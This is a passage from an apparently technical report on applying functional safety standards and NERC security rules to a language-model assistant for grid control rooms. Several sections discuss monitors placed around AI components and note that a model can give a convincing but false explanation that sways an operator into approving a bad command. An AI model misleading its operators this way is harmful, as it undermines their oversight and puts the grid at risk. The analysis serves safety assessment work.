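An assessor who did not develop the system reviews the evidence. The required independence increases with the SIL, from another person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. The IEC writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Commercial bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and exida do, and many suppliers buy a certificate because it makes their products easier to sell.

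A SIL applies to a complete safety function in a particular plant, from the sensor through the controller to the valve, so certifying the controller alone is not enough. HSE accepts suppliers' SIL figures as useful but still expects owners to confirm that the complete function reaches its target. Buyers of a certified language model would need to make a similar check, because the supplier could not have assessed their grid, procedures or operators.

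Developers can also use software that was not developed to IEC 61508. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies two relevant routes in the standard: an assessment of how the software was developed, and evidence that it is "proven in use". For the second, the owner needs records of the same version working under similar conditions and a reporting system that would have captured its failures. Ten years of faultless operation in one plant is weak evidence that the software will work in another plant where it receives different inputs. If a supplier updates its product every few months, the evidence has to be collected again after each update unless the supplier can show that the changes do not matter.

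Whether the standard is compulsory depends on the country and industry. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that companies worldwide follow it, although it is not a harmonised European standard and so does not give a product a presumption of conformity with EU law. Regulators often treat it as accepted good practice, so an owner who departs from it should expect to explain why.

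### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the vote on the third edition's general part. That part was still in development after the vote, and the software part is at the same stage. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so a project starting now should work to the 2010 edition and plan for the change.

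Several revisions would affect a language-model project even if the model stayed outside the safety function. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing, meaning repeat tests after a change, and for the offline tools that developers use to build and check software, which could include a coding assistant. Developers will also have to analyse possible software failures while designing the architecture, instead of leaving this to the final assessment. The general part adds rules on the independence of the people who check the work. The 2025 draft brings some AI software into scope using classes from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

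### Protection relays

Utilities rarely assign a SIL to the relays that protect their lines. They rely on standard tests, duplicate relays and the backup protection described earlier.

The first step is the type test, in which the manufacturer or a laboratory tests samples of a new relay design. IEC 60255-1 contains the common requirements, and other parts of the series cover electromagnetic interference, electrical safety and individual functions such as overcurrent or distance protection. IEC 61850 governs communication within substations. Its conformance tests check whether a relay sends and receives messages in the prescribed form, but not whether a trip was correct.

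A type test cannot cover the settings for a particular line. If the engineer specifies a multiplier of 0.1 for the overcurrent curve from the first section, the relay should trip after 1.0 second when the current is twice the threshold. If a technician enters 1 by mistake, the relay waits 10 seconds, and a backup relay may disconnect a much larger area first.

Commissioning tests are meant to catch this kind of error. Technicians check the installed relay's trip times against the engineer's calculations, inspect the wiring and make the relay open its breaker. If relays at both ends of a line work together, technicians test both ends at once. The utility repeats tests throughout the relay's life. NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, allows up to six years between tests of a relay without self-monitoring and up to twelve for a computer-based relay that monitors itself and reports its faults.

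Engineers also have to balance the risk that a relay fails to trip when it should against the risk that it trips when it shouldn't. They call a relay dependable if it avoids the first error and, in another sense of the word, secure if it avoids the second. Making a relay more sensitive generally improves dependability but makes false trips more likely. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by an IEEE PSRC working group, explains that protection engineers have preferred fairly simple, transparent methods based on physics because lives and expensive equipment depend on them.

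The working group sees a place for machine learning where good physical models are missing, such as in finding a fault whose current is too low for an ordinary relay to detect. It objects to replacing proven methods without a clear justification, even if those methods occasionally fail. If a learned method uses the same measurements as the relay, why should it do better? If it uses abstract patterns with no visible connection to the physics, why should anyone trust it in a new situation? These questions concern specialised classifiers with a narrow task, and they would be harder to answer for a general language model, which would also be far too slow for the task.

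### Nuclear instrumentation

Nuclear plants have their own version of IEC 61508. IEC (2026) published the third edition of IEC 61513, its top-level standard for nuclear instrumentation, in June 2026. Designers sort functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety. Automatic reactor shutdown is in category A, and supporting functions with a less direct role are in category C. The systems that perform these functions fall into classes 1, 2 and 3. A class 1 system may also perform lower-category functions, but its most important function determines the requirements for the whole system.

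For nuclear plants, IEC 60880 covers category A software, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. The second edition of IEC 60880, *Nuclear power plants* (IEC, 2006), covers the whole life of the software, including self-monitoring, periodic tests, development tools and the qualification of software written for another purpose. In the United States, IEEE 7-4.3.2 contains the criteria for digital devices in nuclear safety systems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses it with some exceptions. The IEC and IEEE standards are converging. IEC/IEEE (2026) lists a joint edition of IEC 60880, whose final text was registered in January 2026. IEEE users may apply this edition to software in their highest safety class.

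Predictable behaviour is central to these requirements. A typical reactor protection computer repeats a fixed cycle in which it reads the sensors, compares the readings with limits and sends its decision. Designers assign its memory in advance and avoid features that could make one cycle take longer than another. They can then calculate the longest possible response time and show that it, and not just the average, is short enough for every accident in the plant's safety analysis.

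A plant may use four identical protection channels for redundancy and require two to agree before it shuts the reactor down. Random hardware faults are unlikely to disable three channels at once, but a software mistake exists in all four and can make them all fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The usual defences are simpler software and a backup that works differently, such as one built without a computer. Four copies of the same language model would have the same weakness, and agreement between them would be poor evidence that their answer was right.

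The regulator makes the final decision. It assesses the instrumentation as part of the safety of the whole plant and can demand further analysis or refuse permission. A supplier may obtain general acceptance of its equipment first, but the plant owner must still show that it suits the particular reactor, and significant changes may need new approval. This is the most demanding of the four routes and the clearest model of independent judgement, because the organisation that wants to use the software does not decide whether it is good enough.

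### Control-room software

An EMS usually carries no product safety certificate. The usual justification is that other safeguards limit the harm it can do. Relays clear faults without it, operators can reject its results and telephone power stations, and a backup control centre can take over. Cybersecurity rules apply to many of these systems but do not cover the quality of the software's advice. The utility decides whether the product is fit for use, mainly through tests specified in the purchase contract.

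In the factory acceptance test, before delivery, the utility's staff run scripted cases on the new system, often with a model of their own grid. They may compare a power-flow result with a known solution, flood the system with alarms, or switch off a server to see whether another takes over. The site acceptance test repeats the important cases with the utility's own networks and equipment. Technicians also check each connection, for example by confirming that a signal from breaker 47 appears on the screen as breaker 47. IEC 62381 describes factory and site acceptance tests for the process industry, but an EMS contract can define its own tests and pass criteria.

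Before switching to a new system, many utilities run it in parallel with the old one. Both receive live measurements, but only the old system can send commands, so an error in the new one cannot affect the grid. Staff investigate any difference between the two systems' outputs. This method suits a language-model adviser well because the utility can compare its recommendations with what operators did. However, the parallel run is short, and six quiet weeks may include no serious overload.

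Simulators can fill some of that gap. Utilities already use them to train operators on blackouts and other rare events, and can connect new software to the same simulated grid. The results depend on whether the simulation resembles the real event. If its alarms arrive in neat order and no measurements are missing, a tool may do much better in the trial than in service.

The 2003 North American blackout showed the limits of this evidence. Alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. The vendor, GE Energy, traced the failure to a timing error between parts of the program. One of its managers told the news site SecurityFocus that the product had run for over three million hours without triggering the error. Neither acceptance tests nor long service had exposed it, even though this was conventional software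 with a much narrower task than a language model's.

As a further safeguard, the operators who run North America's high-voltage grid must pass a NERC examination and keep up their training to stay certified. NERC also certifies the organisations that act as transmission operators or reliability coordinators, and may review that certification when a major EMS change affects the tools operators use to understand the grid. These measures establish that competent people are in charge, but an examination in grid operation does not show that a candidate would notice a language model's plausible mistake. A utility would have to train and test for that separately.

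In the overloaded-line example, the utility would define a correct answer from the assistant in the acceptance contract. It would have to specify which combinations of power stations it accepts, how late a proposal may arrive and which further risks the assistant must mention. A script containing only "line A trips, reduce the western station by 120 MW" would test for only one of the four failures identified earlier.

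## Where a language model fails the functional safety requirements

IEC 61508 does not forbid artificial intelligence. In the 2010 edition, the table of software architecture techniques rates "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. This rating refers only to AI that corrects faults, although *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, treats it as the standard's guidance on AI in general. Developers can still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to justify it, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*.

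The row therefore tells us very little about whether a language model can meet the standard. A language model that performed a safety function would also have to meet the standard's other software requirements, which are much harder for it to satisfy.

### Eight requirements compared

The fullest comparison of these requirements with AI is in ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. One annex of the report goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and marks most rows as applicable to AI, but it covers only the parts of an AI system that can meet existing standards. These include the libraries that do the arithmetic but usually not the trained model.

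The table below sorts the obstacles for a language model into three kinds. "Principle" means that no known method would meet the requirement, even with full access to the model. "Supplier information" means that only the model's developer has the necessary evidence or control. "Practice" means that the owner could meet the requirement with enough work.

| Requirement | Obstacle | What the owner can still do |
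|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Principle | Specify which proposals are acceptable |
| Traceability from requirement to code | Principle | Trace each requirement to tests |
| Code review | Principle for the model, supplier information for a hosted service's software | Review the software around the model |
| Structural test coverage | Principle | Test groups of situations linked to known hazards |
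| Repeatable behaviour | Practice on the owner's servers, supplier information on a hosted service | Fix the software, settings and random seed |
| Bounded response time | Practice for tasks lasting minutes | Stop late calls and discard their output |
| Control of versions | Practice for a stored model, supplier information for a hosted one | Keep a copy, or fix the version by contract |
| Qualification of development tools | Supplier information for the tools that built the model | Qualify the owner's own tools |

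### Specification and traceability

Developers of conventional safety software write down what the program must do before they write the code. Developers of a machine learning model choose training examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to fit. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no separate requirements to check the model's behaviour against. Khlaaf similarly argues that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

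The seriousness of this problem depends on the task. TR 5469 gives the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian. It is hard to list everything that counts as a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair. Some standards for safety sensors avoid this problem by specifying a measurable result, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it.

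For the overloaded line, a utility could similarly require that every proposal bring all lines within their continuous limits in time and leave the grid able to survive the loss of any one element. Conventional software can check each proposal against that rule. But the rule specifies the proposal, not the model, and it does not cover the accompanying explanation. The assistant that invented a 530 MW limit in the earlier example failed in its explanation as well as its proposal.

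Traceability is harder still. Suppose a requirement forbids raising the western station's output while line B is overloaded. An engineer can point to the lines of code that enforce this rule in a conventional program and to the test that exercises them, but cannot point to a particular set of numbers that enforces it in a language model. Putting the rule in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, gives the engineer a sentence to point to, but the model may not follow it.

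Retraining does not solve this either. According to TR 5469, engineers normally design safety measures that do not interfere with each other and that they can test separately. But training examples added to reduce one risk can change behaviour that the model learned from other examples. A supplier who retrained the assistant to stop confusing the two stations might make it worse at naming breakers, so the utility would have to repeat all its tests.

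### Code review and test coverage

A language model runs on ordinary software, which reviewers can read if they have the code. An owner who runs the model with an open-source program has the code, while the customer of a hosted service depends on the supplier for it. Access to the model's billions of numbers, however, does not make them understandable. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a wrong decision back to the instruction that caused it. TR 5469 describes the numbers in complex neural networks as too complex to understand, analyse and verify in this way.

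Explanations of a language model's behavior do not yet replace a review. Researchers can sometimes identify what part of a neural network is doing, but TR 5469 warns that unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate a safety argument based on that part. An AI system can also give a clear, coherent account of its decision that is wrong or incomplete, so a reviewer should not accept the assistant's explanation as evidence of how it reached its proposal.

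Structural coverage fails for another reason. In the relief-valve program described earlier, the stricter coverage criterion required the tester to try a faulty sensor. Neural networks typically have no separate branch for a case like that. The software performs largely the same multiplications and additions for each token, whether the text describes a storm or a recipe. A tester could cover all the code with a few prompts and learn almost nothing about which answers are wrong. This might meet the requirement on paper, but it would be worthless as safety evidence.

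Covering the inputs would be more useful, but there are too many to test them all. Forty different alarms can arrive in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, even without changes in wording or missing measurements. TR 5469 therefore recommends starting from the hazard analysis. Testers check that their data include every dangerous scenario and its reasonable variations, that the data are numerous and diverse enough, and that the model's results stay stable when a case changes in ways that should not matter. A later section covers the statistical question of how much confidence a given number of tests provides.

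### Repeatability and response time

An assessor needs repeatable behaviour to reproduce a failed test and confirm that a correction works. An owner can make a model give the same output for the same input, though the model then runs somewhat slower. On a hosted service, only the supplier can do this, because it controls the servers.

Safety also depends on similar inputs producing suitable answers. A tester might replace "line B flow 560 MW" with "line B at 112% of continuous limit" and expect an equivalent proposal. Testing can find cases where this fails but cannot rule out others. Some methods can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's classification of it, but TR 5469 notes that such proofs remain difficult to extend to large networks. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input may therefore still be unpredictable, which remains an obstacle in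 principle to meeting the functional safety requirements.

Response time is easier to control. A model's answer takes longer the more tokens it generates, and nobody knows that number in advance, but ordinary software can stop the model after a set time. Suppose the overload assistant may call the model up to five times, for 40 seconds each, and the power-flow solver up to four times, for 90 seconds each. If the calls run one after another, they take at most

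5 × 40 + 4 × 90 = 560 seconds,

or just over nine minutes. That barely fits within the ten minutes that the operator can safely wait in the earlier example. The timer guarantees an end to the waiting but not a usable answer, so the software has to discard any incomplete command and alert the operator.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on using language models to monitor autonomous systems, warns that querying a model may take longer than real-time limits allow. It suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance. These measures may help with some control tasks, but not with protection relays.

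### Versions and development tools

Conventional version control covers code, settings and documentation. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) extends it to data, the development of AI algorithms, outside code and AI tools. For the overload assistant, the controlled version should include:

- the model's numbers and the software that runs them
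- settings such as temperature
- the prompt and the descriptions of available tools
- the procedures and grid data that the model can retrieve

Changing one sentence in the prompt is a software modification, which needs an impact analysis and repeat tests. An owner who stores the model can keep using the tested copy. A customer of a hosted service needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give enough notice before withdrawing it. TR 5469 also calls for records of the training data's origin and quality, which the buyer of a general-purpose model can get only from its developer.

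The last requirement concerns development tools. IEC 61508 is stricter about tools that can put errors into the finished program, such as compilers, than about text editors. Training software can introduce such errors into a neural network. TR 5469 notes that certified tools are hard to use because developers typically rely on commercial off-the-shelf products, although records of successful past use can provide some confidence. A utility that buys a finished model cannot qualify the tools used to build it without the supplier's help.

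More work and disclosure would therefore remove about half of these obstacles. The rest require what the Institution of Engineering and Technology calls alternative safety arguments. In Britain, an owner can argue from first principles where no recognised standard exists, but the Institution recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and much is uncertain.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

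ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers apply AI in safety functions. Its guidance is not binding, and the certification company Nemko points out that a company cannot be certified as complying with it. Its main contribution is a classification by technology and use.

AI technology is in Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose coefficients an engineer has checked could qualify. In Class II, existing standards are not sufficient, but extra methods can supply the missing evidence. In Class III, no known combination of methods is enough. Different parts of one system can belong to different classes.

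The second part of the classification is the usage level. The examples here are from power systems.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | A model decides when to cut off a boiler's fuel |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the shutdown system |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model writes code for the fuel shutdown |
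| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A model writes code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A model's advice causes more emergency shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it because of separation and controls | A model searches old maintenance reports on a separate network |

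For Class I technology, developers can apply existing standards at every level. For Class II, levels A1 to C need additional requirements drawn from the methods in TR 5469. For Class III, the classification table gives no adequate set of methods for levels A1 to C. At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes. Level D is the only level at which the model may keep learning in service.

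TR 5469 expects deep-learning models to be in Class II or III, but does not classify language models specifically. In one of its worked examples, a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images is in Class II at level A1. The network's developers can specify the training images, have two people label each image independently and check a random 10% a third time. A utility that buys a general-purpose language model did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect them. Without such evidence about the training data, Class III is the prudent choice. A smaller model that the utility trained for one narrow task, with data it controlled, would be easier to justify as Class II.

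### AI inside, around and behind a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three cases. In the first, AI performs all or part of the safety function, as in a network that detects pedestrians. This is the hardest case for a language model, because every fundamental obstacle applies to the function meant to prevent harm.

In the second case, a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls. It might switch to a simpler controller or keep the AI's output within safe limits. TR 5469 warns that very tight limits can remove the benefit of using AI, since the limits then largely determine the output.

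*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such an arrangement for cars, whose safety standard grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. An AI component responsible for a grade D function gets a simpler monitor, which developers might verify only to grade B. When the monitor detects a failure, it moves the car to a safe state. The lower grade is the weak point, because if the AI component has earned no safety credit, the monitor has to provide all the protection and should meet grade D.

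A grid control room also can't make the system safe just by stopping, as a car sometimes can. Blocking a bad redispatch prevents further harm, but line B remains overloaded and its 30-minute limit keeps running. The protective software therefore needs a fallback, such as a conventional calculation or a trained operator, that can relieve the line. The section on limiting the model's actions describes how to build this protection.

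In the third case, engineers use AI to develop a safety function, but the AI does not run in the finished system. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on language models in systems engineering, defends a use of this kind, arguing that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. It also predicts that the evidence for certification will be better if engineers record their reasons for design decisions at the time instead of reconstructing them for the assessor.

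This argument is persuasive where people can thoroughly check the output. If a model writes the relief-valve program, the result is ordinary code that engineers can review, trace line by line to the requirements and test in the same way as handwritten code. The tests would expose a missing sensor-health check whether a model or an engineer wrote the program.

The classification table in TR 5469 is stricter, since it gives no adequate methods for Class III technology at levels B1 and B2. The difference matters most if engineers relax their checks because a model did the work. A model that processes the specification incorrectly may generate faulty code and then a test that misses the fault. An independent person should therefore write the tests from the requirements.

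### Classifying the overload assistant

The overload assistant belongs at level C, for which TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the assistant reverses the two stations, the overload gets worse and line B's protection may have to act, so level D does not fit. Levels A1 and A2 do not apply by default, because the assistant prepares a redispatch, which is normally a reliability task and not a safety function.

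An assistant built on a bought-in general-purpose model is Class III at level C under TR 5469. This does not prohibit the assistant, because TR 5469 is only guidance, but the owner cannot cite it as proof that the assistant is acceptable. The owner needs a separate argument that the grid and its protection can tolerate the assistant's errors, including late answers and false explanations.

The level changes if the owner claims enough risk reduction from the assistant to make it part of a safety-related system, as in the earlier alarm-response example. The assistant would then be at level A2 if a person decides, or A1 if it acts automatically. TR 5469 provides no adequate methods for Class III technology at either level.

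A usage level may not show whether an operator must approve the assistant's actions. If the utility removed that approval and let the assistant redispatch generation automatically, the assistant would still be outside any defined safety function and so could remain at level C, but the reversed-stations error would reach the grid before anyone saw it. An owner should record both the usage level and whether the use is advisory or closed-loop.

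Published classifications deserve checking too. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. It assigns the AI to level D because an independent shutdown system uses conventional logic. Level D is reasonable if the AI cannot interfere with the shutdown system or affect how often it must act. But if operators delay ventilation because of a reassuring prediction, the shutdown system may have to act more often, and level C would be the safer classification.

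### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures for the same three cases as TR 5469, and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. Developers would have to use Part 1 together with the relevant functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508.

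The main advance of TS 22440 over TR 5469 would be requirements that an assessor could check. ISO/IEC's artificial intelligence committee prepared TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, the page on Part 2 from the British standards body BSI, describes the committee as working with the IEC's functional safety committee on TS 22440. The two committees need to agree, because a method that satisfies AI specialists may not provide the evidence a safety assessor wants. Part 2 also covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. According to BSI, the examples in Part 3 would apply the framework to particular uses, with the same three cases in scope.

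ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440 as a separate project in May 2024. The period for national standards bodies to comment on the committee draft of Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, and the draft may still change considerably before publication. A utility can use the project's topics to plan its evidence, but should not make a purchase depend on a certificate of conformity with TS 22440.

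The published scopes offer little specific help with a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. BSI describes Part 2 as applying to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, so language models are not excluded, but machine learning is the only technology it is meant to cover in detail. None of the three scopes mentions what a supplier must disclose about training data, how long it must keep a version available, or who must repeat the tests after an update.

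Research on cars points to the same gap. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) distinguishes upstream assurance of the model from downstream assurance of the product that uses it. A carmaker may be responsible for the finished product without having access to the model's internal characteristics. Existing standards contain little on how the two kinds of assurance should connect. A utility is in the same position, and for now it has to use its purchase contract to obtain the information that the standards do not require.

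### When a model outside the safety function needs no SIL

A language model that only helps the operator does not need a SIL if relays and shutdown systems provide the protection, because a SIL applies to a safety function. Owners already use complex control software without a SIL, and requiring one for every assistant would exclude useful tools without necessarily making the plant safer.

The argument depends first on the safety function being independent of the model. The model must not be able to change the protection settings, disable a sensor or overload a computer that the safety function needs. A shared network connection can break this independence even if the two run on separate machines. The owner must also not count the model as a risk reduction, or rely on a response from an operator whom the model could mislead. Human approval does not provide enough separation, because a false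 explanation from the model may persuade the operator to approve the command.

The safety function must also be able to cope with the model's mistakes. Suppose a power station has a shutdown system that fails on 0.009 of demands, the figure calculated for the valve in the previous section. If an emergency occurs once every ten years, the system fails to stop an accident about once in 1,100 years:

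0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009 accidents per year.

If bad advice from the model raises the number of emergencies to one a year, the accident rate rises tenfold, to about once in 111 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. An owner who leaves the model without a SIL therefore has to estimate how many extra emergencies it could cause, or limit its actions so that emergencies stay within the number the shutdown system was designed for.

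Some harms have no separate safety function to prevent them. If the assistant omits the risk to the city's transformer, as in the earlier example, customers could lose power even though every relay works correctly. The assistant does not need a SIL in this case either, but the utility still has to show that the assistant's advice is good enough for the grid.

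## Which mandatory rules apply in North America

North American grid companies must by law follow NERC's reliability standards, even for software that needs no SIL. NERC did not write these standards with language models in mind. Whether its security standards cover an assistant depends mostly on how quickly the assistant's failure could harm the grid.

### Who makes the rules and whom they bind

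Under section 215 of the US Federal Power Act, NERC drafts the standards and FERC approves them. NERC enforces them under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce them itself. Six regional entities, including ReliabilityFirst and Texas RE, carry out most of the audits. Canadian provinces adopt the standards under their own laws.

The standards bind "registered entities", the companies that use, own or operate the high-voltage grid. FERC (2026) estimates that one recent security standard affects 1,673 of them in the United States. In a notice, FERC describes the security standards as results-based, leaving each company to choose its technology and methods. The standards do not certify products, so a utility cannot buy a "NERC-approved" language model. If a transmission operator follows an assistant's bad advice and leaves a line above its limit for too long, it is responsible for the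 violation, not the assistant's supplier.

### The 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. They apply to computers that matter to the bulk electric system (BES), which is roughly the high-voltage network, the larger power stations and the control centres that run them. To find out which computers these are, an owner applies the definition of a BES Cyber Asset, quoted in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. It comes down to five steps:

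1. Check that the device is programmable. A server that runs a language model is.
2. Suppose that the device is unavailable, works badly or is under the control of someone who misuses it.
3. Ask whether this would harm a line, power station or other facility within 15 minutes. The clock starts when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when needed. Malicious code that waits six months before opening a breaker therefore still counts.
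4. Ask whether losing that facility would affect the reliable operation of the BES.
5. Ignore redundancy. The owner cannot argue that losing line B would be harmless because another line could carry its flow.

The owner then groups these assets into BES Cyber Systems and rates each one as high, medium or low impact under the standard CIP-002. The largest control centres are rated high impact. Most systems are in the low-impact tier, which has fewer requirements, as FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains.

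The test is based mainly on how soon harm occurs, not how severe it is. If CAISO's outage-planning tool missed a wrong date, the error might cause trouble the next day, well outside the 15 minutes. In the earlier example, the city's transformer trips hours after the overload assistant's omission, which is also too late to meet the test. Either mistake could black out customers, but neither would bring the software under the CIP standards.

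### The overload assistant in three roles

If lines A and B and both power stations belong to the BES, the result of the test depends on how the assistant's output reaches the grid.

| Role | Path from a wrong output to the grid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The operator reads the proposal and enters the change | Probably out of scope if operators can manage without it |
| Preparer of commands | The operator approves, and the EMS sends the command | Depends on which software enforces the approval |
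| Closed loop | The EMS sends the command immediately | In scope |

Closed-loop use is the easy case. If the assistant reverses the two stations, the flow on line B exceeds its 600 MW emergency limit in under seven minutes.

For an assistant that prepares commands, the word "misused" in the definition matters most. An attacker who takes over the assistant's server will try to skip the approval step. If that step is a button in the assistant's own software, the attacker may be able to send the command directly, and the server is in scope. If the EMS refuses every command that an operator has not approved on a separate screen, the owner can reasonably argue that the assistant cannot harm the grid by itself. That argument is still open to challenge, because an operator who trusts the assistant may approve a bad command within seconds.

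It is hard to tell whether the adviser meets the definition. If it fails to respond, no harm occurs within 15 minutes, because the operator needs ten minutes to find a remedy unaided and line B can carry the overload for 30. But if it gives the reversed advice and the operator takes three minutes to read it and enter the change, line B still exceeds 600 MW within ten minutes. The definition doesn't explicitly exclude harm that depends on a person's decision.

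An assistant can also come under the rules if it runs on a device that shares a protected network with a BES Cyber System. Such a device generally counts as a Protected Cyber Asset, and many of the same requirements apply to it. An owner who wants to keep an advisory assistant out of scope should therefore run it outside that network on exported data, which CISA and its partners also recommend for security reasons.

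### Alrich's argument about advice and control

In February 2026 Tom Alrich, who has blogged about grid security since 2013, took a firm position on using AI for both advice and control in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* He was responding to security specialists who were discussing how to expand the CIP standards so that companies could use AI with the systems those standards cover. He notes that almost all of the standards predate generative AI and contain no provisions for or against it.

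Alrich thinks that advice from a language model is not a problem under the current rules. If a model advises someone with authorised access to a BES Cyber System and that person follows the advice, the model itself has no impact on the grid within 15 minutes, so no CIP requirement applies to it.

This reading is sensible for an assistant that operators consult in addition to their normal screens, but less convincing for one they depend on. By Alrich's own description, the CIP standards cover systems that monitor the grid as well as those that control it. An alarm display doesn't open breakers, and a person decides how to respond to each alarm, but operators can miss an emergency if the display fails. If a utility replaced its alarm list with a language model's summary, operators would depend on the summary in the same way, and it would be odd to treat it as only advice. An owner should ask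 what operators would still see if the assistant stopped responding or left something out, and keep a record of the answer for the auditor.

Alrich argues that an AI agent should never run a system that operates or monitors the grid. He thinks people accept a risky technology only if they can assess the risk before using it and are confident that the supplier will fix serious problems or at least warn them. In his view, a language model meets neither condition. Nobody can read its internal workings as an engineer can read the if-then rules of an older expert system, so nobody can rule out that it will disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. When a fault appears, the supplier can suppress that instance but cannot show that the fault won't return in a slightly different form.

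Alrich's point about repairs is convincing, and it agrees with the difficulty of retraining described in the previous section. He asks too much when he writes that the grid needs "100% certainty", since no component provides it and even SIL 4 permits some dangerous failures. The more useful objection is that an owner cannot yet say how often a language model would take a dangerous action, or show that a correction has worked. Conventional software that blocks dangerous commands would weaken this objection, but Alrich does not consider such software. His examples add little, since he got most of them by asking Google's AI for cases of harm, and they include a racist chatbot, invented legal cases and a self-driving car.

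Alrich also opposes any change to CIP-004, the personnel standard, that would let an AI agent hold access rights as if it were a person who had passed a background check and completed training. He is right that a background check would be meaningless for a model. But this does not settle whether a model may control equipment, because software such as automatic generation control already controls equipment without being treated as a person. Engineers can verify that software's calculation, so the question is again whether they can verify the model's.

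The two halves of Alrich's position are also in tension. If nobody can audit a language model well enough to let it act, nobody can be sure of its advice either, so safety depends on the person who receives it. He concedes that advice would be dangerous to someone who followed it blindly, but he considers such people naive. But the false weather rating in the overload example could fool a competent operator who was short of time. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, covered in the section on operator approval, gives that danger more weight.

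### Access and supplier rules for a model in scope

The CIP standards are mostly about protecting computers from unauthorized access. The table lists the subjects from ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) and what they would mean for a closed-loop assistant in a large control centre.

| Standard | Subject | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
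| CIP-004 | Personnel and training | Staff and supplier engineers with access need background checks, training and authorisation |
| CIP-005 | Electronic security perimeters | Traffic passes through controlled points, and people connecting remotely need multi-factor authentication |
| CIP-007 | Systems security management | The owner manages patches, accounts, malicious code and security logs |
| CIP-011 | Information protection | The owner protects sensitive system details, including any in prompts and stored conversations |
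| CIP-013 | Supply chain risk management | The owner plans for security risks from the supplier before buying |

Other standards in the series cover incident response, recovery and monitoring inside the network. CIP-010 controls configuration changes, so it matters each time a supplier updates a model.

CIP-013 comes closest to regulating the model's developer, but only through the utility that buys the model. The utility's purchasing plan must address matters such as how the supplier reports security incidents, discloses known vulnerabilities and lets customers verify that software is genuine. The plan does not have to cover the model's training data or how often its answers are wrong. An assistant could therefore meet every requirement in the table and still mix up the two power stations.

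FERC changed these standards with two orders on 19 March 2026. In Order 919, it approved 11 revised CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions, including the one for BES Cyber Asset. The changes are mainly meant to accommodate virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several virtual machines, or computers implemented in software. The older rules fit this poorly because they assume that each system has its own hardware. A utility that runs a language model on its own servers would probably use virtual machines, so the revised standards make it easier to include an in-house model in a compliance programme. Under the order's formula, the revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, but a company can adopt them earlier by notifying its regional entity.

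Order 919 also deals with equipment that cannot perform a required security action. Until now, companies have had to apply for an exception. In several requirements, the new wording, "per system capability", lets a company decide for itself that its system is incapable and choose an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that nobody would see how companies used this option, so it told NERC to write criteria, require companies to report each use, and send FERC an annual summary. The owner of a sealed appliance containing a language model might rely on the new wording if the appliance could not produce a required log. No CIP standard requires a company to explain the model's decisions, so the owner would not need an exception for that.

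In Order 918, FERC approved CIP-003-11 for low-impact systems. Owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious traffic in both directions. Two members of the public objected that the standard would require owners to detect intruders but not to respond quickly. FERC declined to add response deadlines, noting that owners already need incident response plans and that NERC intends to write further guidance.

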